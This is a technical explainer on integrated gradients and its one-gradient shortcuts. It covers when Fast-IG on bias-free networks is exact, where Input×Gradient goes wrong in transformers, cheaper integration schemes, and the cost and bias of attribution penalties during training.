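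On a bias-free ReLU network, the score rises in a straight line as the image fades in from zero, so IG's path has no flat region, though the probability after the softmax can still level off. Fast-IG therefore recovers no information from elsewhere on the path. It satisfies IG's axioms but describes only how the model behaves right around the input. That is why IG assigned x₂ zero attribution in the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example at (1, 3), even though lowering x₂ below 1 would lower the output. On these networks, the objection that Input×Gradient is local also applies to IG from zero.

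A constant gradient also makes the sum over m points exact for any m, even m = 1. In 2021, Hesse and colleagues compared Fast-IG with numerically computed IG on their bias-free networks, using the ImageNet validation images. The average relative difference was 1.2% for AlexNet, 0.4% for VGG16 and 0.0% for ResNet-50, against 79% or more for Input×Gradient on the ordinary versions. This close match supports the proof. They attributed the small remaining differences to the numerical approximation of the integral, but that is doubtful because every step has the same gradient. Rounding is a likelier cause, since a relative measure magnifies tiny errors in attributions close to zero. Another possibility is a step placed exactly at the zero input, where every ReLU is at its kink.

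All of this requires a zero baseline. A line from any other baseline generally isn't part of a ray from zero, and it can cross the boundaries where units switch. In the bias-free example, the line from (1, 3) to (3, 1) crosses x₁ = x₂ halfway. The gradient is (−2, 5) before the crossing and (−1, 4) after it, so IG gives −3 to x₁ and −9 to x₂. These add up to −12, the change in output from 13 to 1. Multiplying the gradient at the input by each feature's change would give −2 and −8, which add up to −10 instead. EG averages over many baselines, so removing the biases doesn't make it computable from one gradient.

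### Lower contrast, same predictions

Homogeneity also affects predictions. Multiplying every value in an image by 0.3 multiplies a bias-free classifier's score for each class by 0.3, so the same class still has the highest score and the prediction doesn't change.

Hesse and colleagues tested this in 2021 by lowering the contrast of the ImageNet validation images, multiplying them by decreasing factors. They compared an ordinary AlexNet with a bias-free one, neither of them specially trained for changes in contrast. As the contrast fell, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free network's stayed the same.

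The second result was inevitable for a homogeneous network, so it confirms homogeneity but isn't evidence of wider robustness. The ordinary network's drop is more informative, though training it on low-contrast images might have reduced the gap. Hesse and colleagues also state that the output of a classifier with a softmax doesn't depend on contrast, which is true of the predicted class but not of the probabilities. With two classes scoring 2 and 0, the softmax gives the first a probability of 88%. At 0.3 times the contrast, the scores are 0.6 and 0, and the probability falls to 65%.

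The attributions scale the same way as the scores. Hesse and colleagues show attribution maps for a photograph of a reflex camera at full contrast and at 0.3 times that contrast. On the bias-free AlexNet, the two maps are identical once each is rescaled for display. On the ordinary AlexNet, IG and Input×Gradient each highlight different areas at the two contrasts. The small network with one bias has the same problem: halving the input from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) changes IG's attributions from 0 and 3 to 1.5 and 1, so x₁'s attribution rises even though its value has halved.

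Hesse and colleagues propose this scaling as a further axiom for attribution methods because it makes explanations more predictable. The axiom makes sense for photographs, where contrast often has little to do with what the picture shows. It is harder to defend for a medical model, because doubling all of a patient's readings shouldn't simply double the risk score and every attribution.

Even for photographs, the guarantee covers only the numbers that enter the network. Image classifiers usually subtract the average colour first, so multiplying the normalised values by 0.3 fades the picture towards that average colour. If the original photograph is darkened instead, the subtraction acts like a bias, and the bias-free network's prediction can change.

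## When the one-gradient formula is wrong

On a network that isn't homogeneous, the Fast-IG code gives Input×Gradient instead of IG, without any error message.

### The intercept

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Close to the input x, every unit stays on or stays off, so the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

f(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · zᵢ + b(x), for z near x

The weights wᵢ(x) are the gradient at x. The intercept b(x) is the value that this local formula would give for a zero input. Multiplying each feature by its gradient and adding up the results therefore gives f(x) − b(x), whereas IG from zero adds up to f(x) − f(0). The two totals differ by

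IG total − Input×Gradient total = b(x) − f(0)

Take f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2. Near 2 the function is x − 1, so the gradient is 1 and the intercept is −1. Input×Gradient gives 2 × 1 = 2. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is how much the output rises. Input×Gradient overestimates the rise because it applies the slope at x = 2 to the whole line.

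| Function and input | b(x) | f(0) | Input×Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) at 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) at (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 and −2 | 1 and −1 |

The intercept is a sum over all the biases in the network, where each term is a bias times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) uses this fact. The terms can have either sign, so Input×Gradient can be too high or too low.

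You can test the shortcut by comparing the Input×Gradient total with f(x) − f(0), which takes one gradient evaluation at the input and one forward pass at zero. If the two differ, the shortcut is wrong for that input. It may still be wrong when they agree, as in the last row of the table, where both totals are zero but each attribution is twice what it should be. The error for a single feature is its value times the difference between its gradient at the input and its average gradient along the line, and computing that average requires the full integral.

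### How far off it is on ImageNet

The table gives the full results of Hesse and colleagues' 2021 comparison of Input×Gradient with numerically computed IG. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from IG, with biases | Difference from IG, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
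| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The difference from IG is the gap for each input value divided by the size of its IG attribution, averaged over all values and images. A map of zeros would score exactly 100%, so Input×Gradient on the ordinary VGG16 is about as far from IG as a map of zeros is. Values with tiny IG attributions can inflate the average, so it doesn't show how differently the two methods rank the pixels. It does show that the values from one method can't be substituted for those from the other.

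Accuracy drops slightly for AlexNet and VGG16. For the ResNet it drops by 1.44 percentage points, raising the error rate from 7.44% to 8.88%, or by about a fifth. Hesse and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so some of each difference could be due to chance.

The ResNet in the table is a variant without batch normalisation, and this matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result on a standard ResNet-50. Once training is over, batch normalisation turns a value x into

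(γ/σ) · x + (β − μγ/σ)

where μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. The second part is the bias. With μ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer outputs x/2 − 2, and a ReLU after it switches on at 4 instead of 0. The convolutions in a standard ResNet-50 have no biases to remove, because the batch normalisation after each one would cancel them. Setting β to zero isn't enough either, since the stored mean still contributes −μγ/σ. The table also leaves out any accuracy lost by giving up batch normalisation, because both versions of the ResNet did without it.

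### The baseline is fixed before training

The preprocessing determines which colour Fast-IG's zero baseline represents. Images are usually normalised by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation, so a black pixel enters the network as roughly −2 in each colour channel, while a pixel of the average colour, a dull brownish grey, enters as 0. Fast-IG can therefore give attribution to a blackbird's feathers but gives almost none to a greyish-brown sparrow's. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline favours features far from zero and that this can mislead.

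IG lets a user choose a different baseline and rerun the explanation, but Fast-IG's baseline is fixed at zero. Measuring the input from a new baseline x′ would add a bias Wx′ to the first layer, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and the one-gradient formula requires a network without biases. To get a black baseline, one would have to train the network on images in which black is zero, and Fast-IG would then give black pixels no attribution.

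In tabular data, an all-zero baseline can represent an impossible input. If a model has one column each for "never smoked", "used to smoke" and "smokes", the baseline represents a patient who belongs to none of the three groups.

### Explaining a different model

Fast-IG explains the bias-free network, not the ordinary one it replaces. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images and rely on different features, so an auditor can't treat attributions from a bias-free copy of a bank's model as an explanation of the original.

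Retraining also takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so the 100 epochs that Hesse and colleagues used come to about 120 million forward and backward passes. The same number would run 128-step IG on about 940,000 images, so retraining just to speed up explanations saves computation only for someone who needs roughly that many or more. If the network has to be trained anyway, leaving out the biases takes no extra computation, though it does reduce accuracy.

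In 2026, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proposed a different change to the model, one that permits any baseline. Its design, PolyGIN, is a graph neural network, which processes data such as molecules as nodes and links. PolyGIN replaces each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, so the output is a polynomial in the inputs. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so with four blocks the degree is at most 16, and the gradient along the line has degree at most 15. Gauss–Legendre spacing with m points integrates any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly, so eight gradient evaluations give exact IG apart from rounding.

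Compared with a standard network of the same depth, PolyGIN lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets and gained 0.7 points on the fifth. On three of the five, it trained for 2 to 8 times as many epochs. The number of points doubles with each block, so the method is practical only for shallow networks. A 12-block version would need 2,048 points, more than most people use for ordinary IG.

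### Layer normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, aren't homogeneous even without biases. They contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same.

For any such scale-invariant function, f(αx) = f(x) for every α > 0, which is homogeneity of degree 0. Euler's theorem then gives

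Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ = 0

The Input×Gradient attributions add up to zero, whatever the output is. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) equals 3/4 at (3, 1). Its gradient there is (1/16, −3/16), so the attributions are 3/16 and −3/16.

IG from zero doesn't solve this. The output is 3/4 everywhere on the line from zero to (3, 1), except at zero, where the function is undefined. The gradient at αx is 1/α times the gradient at x, so it grows without limit near the baseline. With 50 evenly spaced steps, IG gives 0.84 and −0.84. With 500, it gives 1.27 and −1.27, and more steps increase both magnitudes further.

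Real layer normalisation adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, which defines the function at zero and makes the integral finite. But almost all of the change in output happens very close to the baseline, where there are few integration steps. Suppose a layer normalises two numbers, 1 and −1, with ε = 0.00001, a common default. The first output is almost exactly 1 for this input and 0 when both inputs are zero.

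| Method | Total attribution |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.00001 |
| IG, 50 steps | 0.03 |
| IG, 500 steps | 0.68 |
| IG, 5,000 steps | 0.97 |
| Exact IG | 1.00 |

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the general rule that, for Input×Gradient, passing back through layer normalisation multiplies the total attribution by ε/(ε + variance). Mehri and colleagues proved the counterpart for IG, that with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the total attribution for a layer normalisation goes to zero as ε does. The problem is usually milder in a whole transformer, because skip connections carry signals around many of these layers, and position information often keeps the layers' inputs away from zero even if the token embeddings are zero. A nonzero baseline also helps, because the line from baseline to input then generally doesn't run straight out from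 the point where the function jumps.

### Attention and GELU

Attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights come from a softmax over scores. Each score is a product of two tokens, so doubling the input quadruples the scores and changes the weights.

Suppose there are two tokens with values 1 and 0, and the first token attends to both. Its scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73. IG from zero attributes all of that to the first token. Input×Gradient attributes 1.12 to it, about 50% more, because it adds the token's effect on the weights to its effect through its value. The excess of 0.39 is twice the covariance between scores and values under the softmax weights, as Ali and colleagues' formula predicts.

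GELU, a smooth activation that many transformers use instead of ReLU, has a similar but smaller problem. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 1 it outputs 0.84, but Input×Gradient gives 1.08. At z = 3 the two differ by less than 2%, because GELU approaches ReLU for large inputs.

Ali and colleagues tested the consequences on whole transformers in 2022. In a transformer trained to recognise handwritten digits, the Input×Gradient totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to match. Their fix still takes one gradient evaluation. It treats the attention weights and the layer normalisation denominators as constants during the backward pass, which makes these layers linear.

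Mehri and colleagues extended this remedy to gated activations such as GELU. In 2024 they tested it on seven vision transformers, six of them large. In the deletion test, they removed image patches in order of importance and measured accuracy, reversing the scale so that higher is better. In the overlap test, they measured how well the maps matched the object's outline.

| Method | Deletion (reversed) | Overlap with object |
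|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| IG, 50 steps | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Input×Gradient, corrected | 45.1 | 54.8 |

Using IG's 50 gradients instead of one helped little here, and neither standard method was far above random. IG's totals differed from the change in output by 6.2 on average, in units of the class scores, so 50 steps were far too few for the sum to converge. The table therefore compares one gradient with a poor approximation of IG's integral.

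They also tested which layers matter most, using a more elaborate method that adds up corrected Input×Gradient maps from every layer. Leaving layer normalisation uncorrected lowered the method's deletion results by 25% to 34%, and leaving attention uncorrected lowered them by 8% to 11%. Leaving GELU-type activations uncorrected, or omitting the biases' contributions, changed them by less than half a per cent, so removing a transformer's biases would probably correct little of the error.

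The corrected gradients are useful, but they are not IG. If an attention weight is treated as a constant, a token that matters only by directing attention elsewhere gets no credit. The result also depends on how the programmer writes the function. In the product x₁x₂, all the credit goes to whichever variable is not treated as a constant, so the method violates implementation invariance.

### One gradient against several in recent transformers

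Much of the recent evidence comes from attribution patching, which estimates how much a component inside a network matters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, defines the estimate as the change in the component's activation between two inputs, multiplied by one gradient of a performance measure. This is the one-gradient formula with the second input as the baseline.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) checked these estimates in small transformers by swapping the activations and measuring the effects. In fully trained models, the one-gradient estimates were anticorrelated with the measured effects, and the paper used IG instead. Saturation is a likely cause, since the performance measure has a small gradient when a model already performs its task well.

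*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reran its main analysis of a language model with one to seven steps. The analysis measured a difference in how similar certain attributions were to one another. With one step, the difference was 0.06 and its 95% interval included zero, so a researcher using one gradient would have found no clear effect. The difference was 0.10 with two or three steps and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven.

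For other purposes the difference is small. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used attributions to pick out the essential steps in a model's written reasoning on maths problems, where a smaller selection is better. In one comparison, the selection contained 27.8% of the reasoning steps with the plain gradient, 29.2% with Input×Gradient and 26.1% with five-step IG, with standard deviations of about 14 points. The paper used the plain gradient because it took much less computation. But five steps may be too few for a fair test of IG, which needed 500 to 1,000 steps on language models in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*.

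More steps don't always improve the explanation, even if they make the integral more accurate. *GrAInS* (2025) found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad for both language models and models that also take images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found the opposite in a test where a model had to complete a text with a political leaning. The decisive word was "Columbia", but adding IG's path to the paper's method shifted the credit to tokens early in the text. The paper attributes this to large gradients close to the baseline, where the inputs don't resemble text. The 1/α growth of the gradient under layer normalisation would produce this pattern.

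One gradient seems good enough for a rough ranking in some transformers, but it can miss an effect or give it the wrong sign. Anyone who relies on it should first compare it with IG, or with measured effects, on a sample of inputs.

### Cheaper integration on an unchanged network

For an ordinary network that nobody wants to retrain, the remaining option is to compute the integral with fewer gradients. If the network is piecewise linear, one can compute IG exactly by finding every point where a unit switches. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, estimate that this takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, so it is rarely worthwhile.

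Another approach is to place the steps where they matter most. Because an image classifier's output often levels off early on the path, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, let the spacing depend on how fast it changes. In their example, the probability of the correct class had already reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along, against 0.89 for the finished image. Their method works as follows:

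1. Divide the line into a few equal intervals and run the model forward at the boundaries.
2. Give each interval a number of steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across it.
3. Run ordinary IG within each interval and add up the results.

The square root keeps flat intervals from getting almost no steps. On the classifier InceptionV3, this allocation was 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing at reaching the same completeness gap, and the speedup was larger at stricter tolerances. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the time.

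Swain and Singhi instead chose one set of points for all images. They measured how quickly the gradient changes along the path for 200 images, computed the spacing that minimises a bound on the error, and reused it. They also tested InceptionV3. The figures are the completeness gap relative to the change in output:

| Steps | Even spacing | Optimised spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
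| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Optimised spacing saves somewhat less than half the steps at low step counts and none at 128, where the gap is still above the usual 5% limit. The paper's advertised fourfold saving is for Blur IG, a variant whose path sharpens a blurred image. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Integrated Decision Gradients* that adaptive steps let their own variant match 600 even steps with 50, but had little effect on plain IG. Bhat and Raychowdhury's larger saving may come from adapting the steps to each image. All these savings are much smaller than the hundredfold saving that Fast-IG offers on a bias-free network.

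A better integration rule, such as Gauss–Legendre, can be more accurate, but only if the gradient changes smoothly along the line. For f(x) = x³ with baseline 1 and input 3, two Gauss–Legendre points give the exact answer, 26, while two evenly spaced steps give 39. For ReLU(x − 1) with baseline 0 and input 3, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 a third of the way along, and the correct answer is 2. Four Gauss–Legendre points give 1.5, which is further off than the 2.25 from four even steps.

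It is therefore safer to increase the number of points until the attributions stop changing much. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) computes its attributions with 16 Gauss–Legendre points and again with 32, and keeps doubling the number until the attributions change by no more than about 0.1%. It compares whole sets of attributions, so errors that cancel in the total still show up. Of the four cases it reports, three stopped at 32 points and one needed 64, with completeness errors of at most 0.00001. The 16-point and 32-point rules have no points in common, so stopping at 32 takes 48 gradient evaluations.

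Some models need even fewer steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains graph-based models of the Earth system, using the average climate as the baseline. Using more than four steps hardly changed its attribution maps. Four steps recovered 99.42% of the shift in one temperature prediction, though the gap sometimes exceeded 5%.

Difficult inputs can also get more steps than easy ones. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) ran IG on networks that predict properties of porous crystals. On one network, 96.4% of the crystals were within the 5% limit with 256 steps, and 99.2% were with 512. Running every crystal with 256 steps and rerunning only the failures with 512 would take an average of about 274 gradient evaluations per crystal, instead of 512. *XU-RS* used its highest setting, 2,048 points, only for a few difficult reference inputs. Not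 counting trial runs and checks, its final calculation took 27.9% of the points it would have needed with 2,048 for every input.

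## Using the two methods during training

Erion et al. and Hesse et al. designed their methods mainly for training networks rather than explaining finished ones. Explaining one prediction takes one run of an attribution method, and a user can usually wait a few seconds for it. A training procedure that controls a network's attributions has to recompute them for every example at every step, because each step changes the weights.

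### The penalised loss

An attribution prior is a penalty on a model's attributions added to its training loss. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training examples of

L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · Ω(A(f_θ, x))

L is the ordinary loss, which measures how far the prediction for x is from the correct answer y. A is the set of attributions. Ω reduces them to a single number, which is larger the less they fit what the user wants, and λ sets the weight of that number.

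Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used such a penalty on a model that detects toxic comments. The ordinary model gave "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. They set a target attribution of zero for words that name a group of people, and penalised the squared distance from it:

Ω = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of word i and tᵢ is its target. After training with the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments was 95.8% with the penalty and 95.5% without it.

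The earliest attribution priors penalised plain gradients. Because of saturation, a network can keep this penalty low by being flat at the training examples while still relying on the feature it was meant to ignore. Liu and Avci fixed this by using IG instead.

But IG made training much slower. Liu and Avci's training time rose from 1 minute to 30 with 50 steps per attribution, and to 6 with 10 steps. The thirtyfold increase was with a single baseline, and averaging over several would take longer. Attributions take more computation in training than in an ordinary explanation because they are built from gradients with respect to the input, and updating the weights requires differentiating those gradients again. Liu and Avci had already saved some of this work by not letting the penalty update the word embeddings directly.

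### One draw per example

Erion and colleagues replaced IG with EG and argued that one draw per example is enough during training. Their argument starts from the fact that each training step already estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. The estimate is noisy, but the errors mostly average out over thousands of steps. If errors in the attributions also average out, a step can use a single draw, which adds only one gradient evaluation per example.

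The baselines can come from the same batch, which saves memory and the time it would take to read extra data. Suppose a batch contains the images A, B, C and D. Shifting it by one place gives D, A, B, C, so A gets D as its baseline, B gets A, C gets B and D gets C. A second shift gives every image another baseline. This works as long as the number of draws, k, is smaller than the batch size. Each draw still takes a gradient evaluation.

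With k = 1, every training image serves as a baseline once per epoch, but for only one other image. Each image therefore gets one draw per epoch, or 60 draws in the 60 epochs for which Erion and colleagues trained their network for handwritten digits. The network is very different by the last draw from what it was at the first, so no single image ever gets an accurate attribution. The argument for using k = 1 therefore depends on the weight updates averaging out.

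### When the errors don't average out

The updates average out to the right value if the penalty is a linear function of the attributions. Most useful penalties aren't linear. Take a squared penalty on one attribution. Call the exact EG attribution A, the estimate from k draws Â, and the variance of a single draw V. The estimate is unbiased, but its square isn't:

E[Â²] = A² + V/k

For the function x₁x₂ from earlier sections, A is −1/2, so the exact penalty is 0.25. V is 13/12, so the penalty with one draw averages 0.25 + 13/12 ≈ 1.33, more than five times as much. More training steps don't help, because every step has the same bias and the average only gets closer to 1.33.

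The extra term V/k also changes which weights are best, because V depends on the weights. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, the input is x = 1, and the baselines −1 and 1 are equally likely. A draw is then either 2w or 0, so its mean is w and its variance is w². If the user wants x to have an attribution of 1, the exact penalty is (w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. With k draws, training minimises

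(w − 1)² + w²/k

This is smallest at w = k/(k + 1). Ignoring the ordinary loss, the trained model has these attributions:

| Draws per example | Exact EG attribution after training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

With one draw, the attribution ends up at half its target, however long training lasts.

In *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem of applying a nonlinear function to an average estimated from a few samples. They point out that training with a fixed number of samples, k, is ordinary training on a different objective. If the nonlinear function is smooth, like a square, the difference between the two objectives shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. If it has kinks, like an absolute value, they can only guarantee 1/√k, so halving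 the difference may take four times as many samples.

The bias isn't always harmful. If the model is linear and all the targets are zero, using one draw doubles the squared penalty on average over the training data, and the user can undo that by halving λ. For squares and absolute values, noise can only raise the average penalty, so if the average one-draw penalty is zero, the exact penalty is zero too. The one-draw version can also penalize effects that cancel out in exact EG. In the earlier example with f(x) = x and the baselines 0 and 2, each draw gives 1 or −1, so a penalty on absolute values still counts the feature.

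For a squared penalty, using two independent draws Â₁ and Â₂ removes the bias, because the product (Â₁ − t)(Â₂ − t) has expected value (A − t)². This requires two gradient evaluations instead of one. The product is noisy and can be negative, but the noise averages out.

Erion and colleagues used one draw in their image experiments, 10 for the gene network and 100 for the sparse medical model. Their results therefore support the one-draw argument for images but provide little evidence about it elsewhere.

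### Smoother attributions on images

In their 2019 image experiments, Erion and colleagues started from the idea that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally. Their penalty adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of adjacent pixels:

Ω = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|

where φᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j. A network could cheat by shrinking all its attributions, so they first divided each map by its standard deviation.

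The researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They trained three versions of each network, five times each: an ordinary one, one with the penalty on EG attributions, and one with the same penalty on plain gradients. They then compared the versions on test images with increasing amounts of random noise.

The EG version was the most robust to noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network at high noise levels. But on clean CIFAR-10 images its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, so it made about twice as many errors. That loss is hard to justify unless the user expects very noisy images.

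The size of the drop in accuracy depended partly on how Erion and colleagues chose λ. They picked the value that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.925, but the EG penalty made the network only modestly more robust, as did the gradient penalty. On MNIST with the 1% limit, the two penalties did about equally well against noise. EG's clear advantage over plain gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on accepting a large loss of accuracy.

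Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained VGG16 with the penalty for one epoch lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%. Another quarter of an epoch with λ doubled lowered it to 67.4%. The EG attribution maps became clearer, but so did maps from IG and plain gradients, which suggests that the penalty changed the network itself, not just its EG maps.

### A gene network for leukaemia drugs

The second application used the activity of a patient's genes to predict how well a drug kills that patient's leukaemia cells. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, with 30,816 patient-drug combinations. Erion and colleagues tested the network on the 20% of patients they had left out of its training data.

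Biologists already know a lot about which genes work together. The penalty used this knowledge in the form of a network of gene interactions in related tissue:

Ω = Σᵢ,ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i over all examples. The penalty is large if two strongly linked genes have very different importance.

They first trained a network with two hidden layers in the usual way, then added five epochs that alternated between the ordinary loss and the penalty, with 10 draws per example. Over 10 retrainings, the network trained with the penalty predicted drug response significantly better than the one trained without it (p = 0.002). It also beat a graph convolutional network, which builds the gene links into its architecture (p = 0.004).

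Several checks make this the most convincing of the three applications. Replacing the gene network with a random one removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the biological information in the network and not from extra smoothing. Training for five more epochs without the penalty didn't help either. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant improvement, which supports using EG. However, the p-values measure variation between retrainings, not how much the result would change with different patients.

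The most important genes in the penalised network also belonged to many more known biological pathways. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty spreads importance across linked genes and would tend to produce that result even if the network had learned nothing new about leukaemia.

### A sparse model from 100 patients

The third application used records of about 13,000 people from an American health survey. The task was to use 35 variables, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, to predict whether someone would still be alive ten years later. Giving each category its own column produced 118 features.

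Erion and colleagues wanted a model that relies on a few features, because such a model might learn from less data and require fewer medical tests. They trained on only 100 patients, used another 100 to choose settings, and evaluated the model on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

Their penalty rewards a high Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With p features, it is

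G = Σᵢ,ⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

If four features have equal importance, G is 0. If one of them has all the importance, G is 0.75, the highest possible value for four features. The Gini coefficient depends only on how unequal the values are. The more familiar L1 penalty adds up absolute sizes, so it can be lower for many tiny weights than for a single large one.

The Gini penalty on EG attributions gave more accurate and sparser models than L1 penalties, a group version of L1, or no penalty (p < 0.0001). Accuracy here means ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. An L1 penalty on EG attributions did worse, as did a Gini penalty on plain gradients, so both the Gini penalty and EG contributed to the improvement.

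All 100 training patients served as baselines for every attribution. This is practical with 100 patients and a small network, but not with a million images.

### Fast-IG on the same task

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues repeated the sparsity experiment with the original code, limiting each attribution to one gradient. They compared one-draw EG, the plain gradient, the gradient of the log output, and Fast-IG on a network without biases. They kept the Gini penalty and again averaged over 200 random samples of patients.

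Fast-IG gave the highest ROC-AUC of the four. Removing the biases from a network trained without any penalty hardly changed its ROC-AUC, so Fast-IG's advantage doesn't seem to come from removing them.

Hesse and colleagues then increased the number of draws for EG. Its ROC-AUC rose steadily and matched Fast-IG's at about 32 draws. With more draws, EG was slightly better, which they attributed to Fast-IG's fixed baseline and lack of bias terms.

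This contradicts the claim that one draw is enough, at least for this task. One reason may be that the sampling noise was averaged over few updates. All 100 patients fit into one batch and training lasted 100 epochs, so the network received only 100 updates, compared with about 72,000 for the MNIST network, which trained on 60,000 images in batches of 50. The Gini penalty is also nonlinear, so sampling noise biases it. Fast-IG avoids both problems because it has no sampling error.

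The figure of 32 is rough and probably too high. Hesse and colleagues explain in their supplement that they chose λ for EG with one draw and kept it when they increased the number of draws, k. With a nonlinear penalty, changing k changes the objective, so the best λ may change too. Choosing λ again for each k could have let EG catch up with fewer draws.

The task also suits Fast-IG's zero baseline unusually well. Erion and colleagues had rescaled every feature to have a mean of zero, so the baseline represented an average patient. On data where zero represents something odd, Fast-IG's penalty would train the model using attributions measured against that odd reference, and more computation wouldn't fix this.

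### Time and memory

Hesse and colleagues also timed training on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and two images per batch. They used 32 draws for EG because the two methods had matched at that number on the medical data.

| | EG, 32 draws | Fast-IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | 1.12 s | 0.0086 s | 130 |
| GPU memory | 14.57 GB | 4.21 GB | 3.5 |

With two images per batch, an epoch on ImageNet would take about 600,000 iterations. At these speeds, 100 epochs would take about 6 days with Fast-IG and more than two years with EG.

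The factor of 130 is hard to explain. EG uses 32 times as many gradient evaluations for the penalty, but both methods also compute the ordinary loss, so the ratio of total times should be below 32. Liu and Avci's figures fit this pattern, with 50 steps making training 30 times slower and 10 steps making it 6 times slower. The memory ratio also fits, since both methods store the network and its ordinary training data.

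Hesse and colleagues don't explain why the time ratio is so much larger. Reading data may be part of the reason. In a batch of two, each image has only one other image to use as a baseline, so shifting the batch can't provide 32 baselines and the program has to get them elsewhere. The way the EG code handles its draws could also matter. A saving of up to 32 times is a safer expectation than 130 times, and EG with one draw should take about as long as Fast-IG.

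The comparison also assumes that ImageNet needs the same 32 draws as a medical dataset with 118 features. Erion and colleagues used one draw on images, and Hesse and colleagues didn't test how many draws a prior on ImageNet would need.

### Attribution priors since then

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tested Hesse and colleagues' bias-free networks on a different task, keeping attributions inside boxes drawn around the objects in a photograph. The penalty reduced attribution to the background somewhat, and by more than in ordinary networks, but the pixel-level maps remained noisy for many images. The penalty worked much better on B-cos networks, whose layers are designed to make explanations clearer. So even when a single gradient gives exact IG attributions, the penalty may not produce clean maps.

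Neither EG nor Fast-IG seems to have become the standard choice for training. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) still uses Liu and Avci's loss with plain IG, on models that identify a user's intent from a sentence. It gives each sentence its own target words instead of one list for all sentences. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common approach for small language models: train a model once, compute its IG attributions on the training data, and use them as targets when training again. The paper warns that these targets can carry over the first model's biases.

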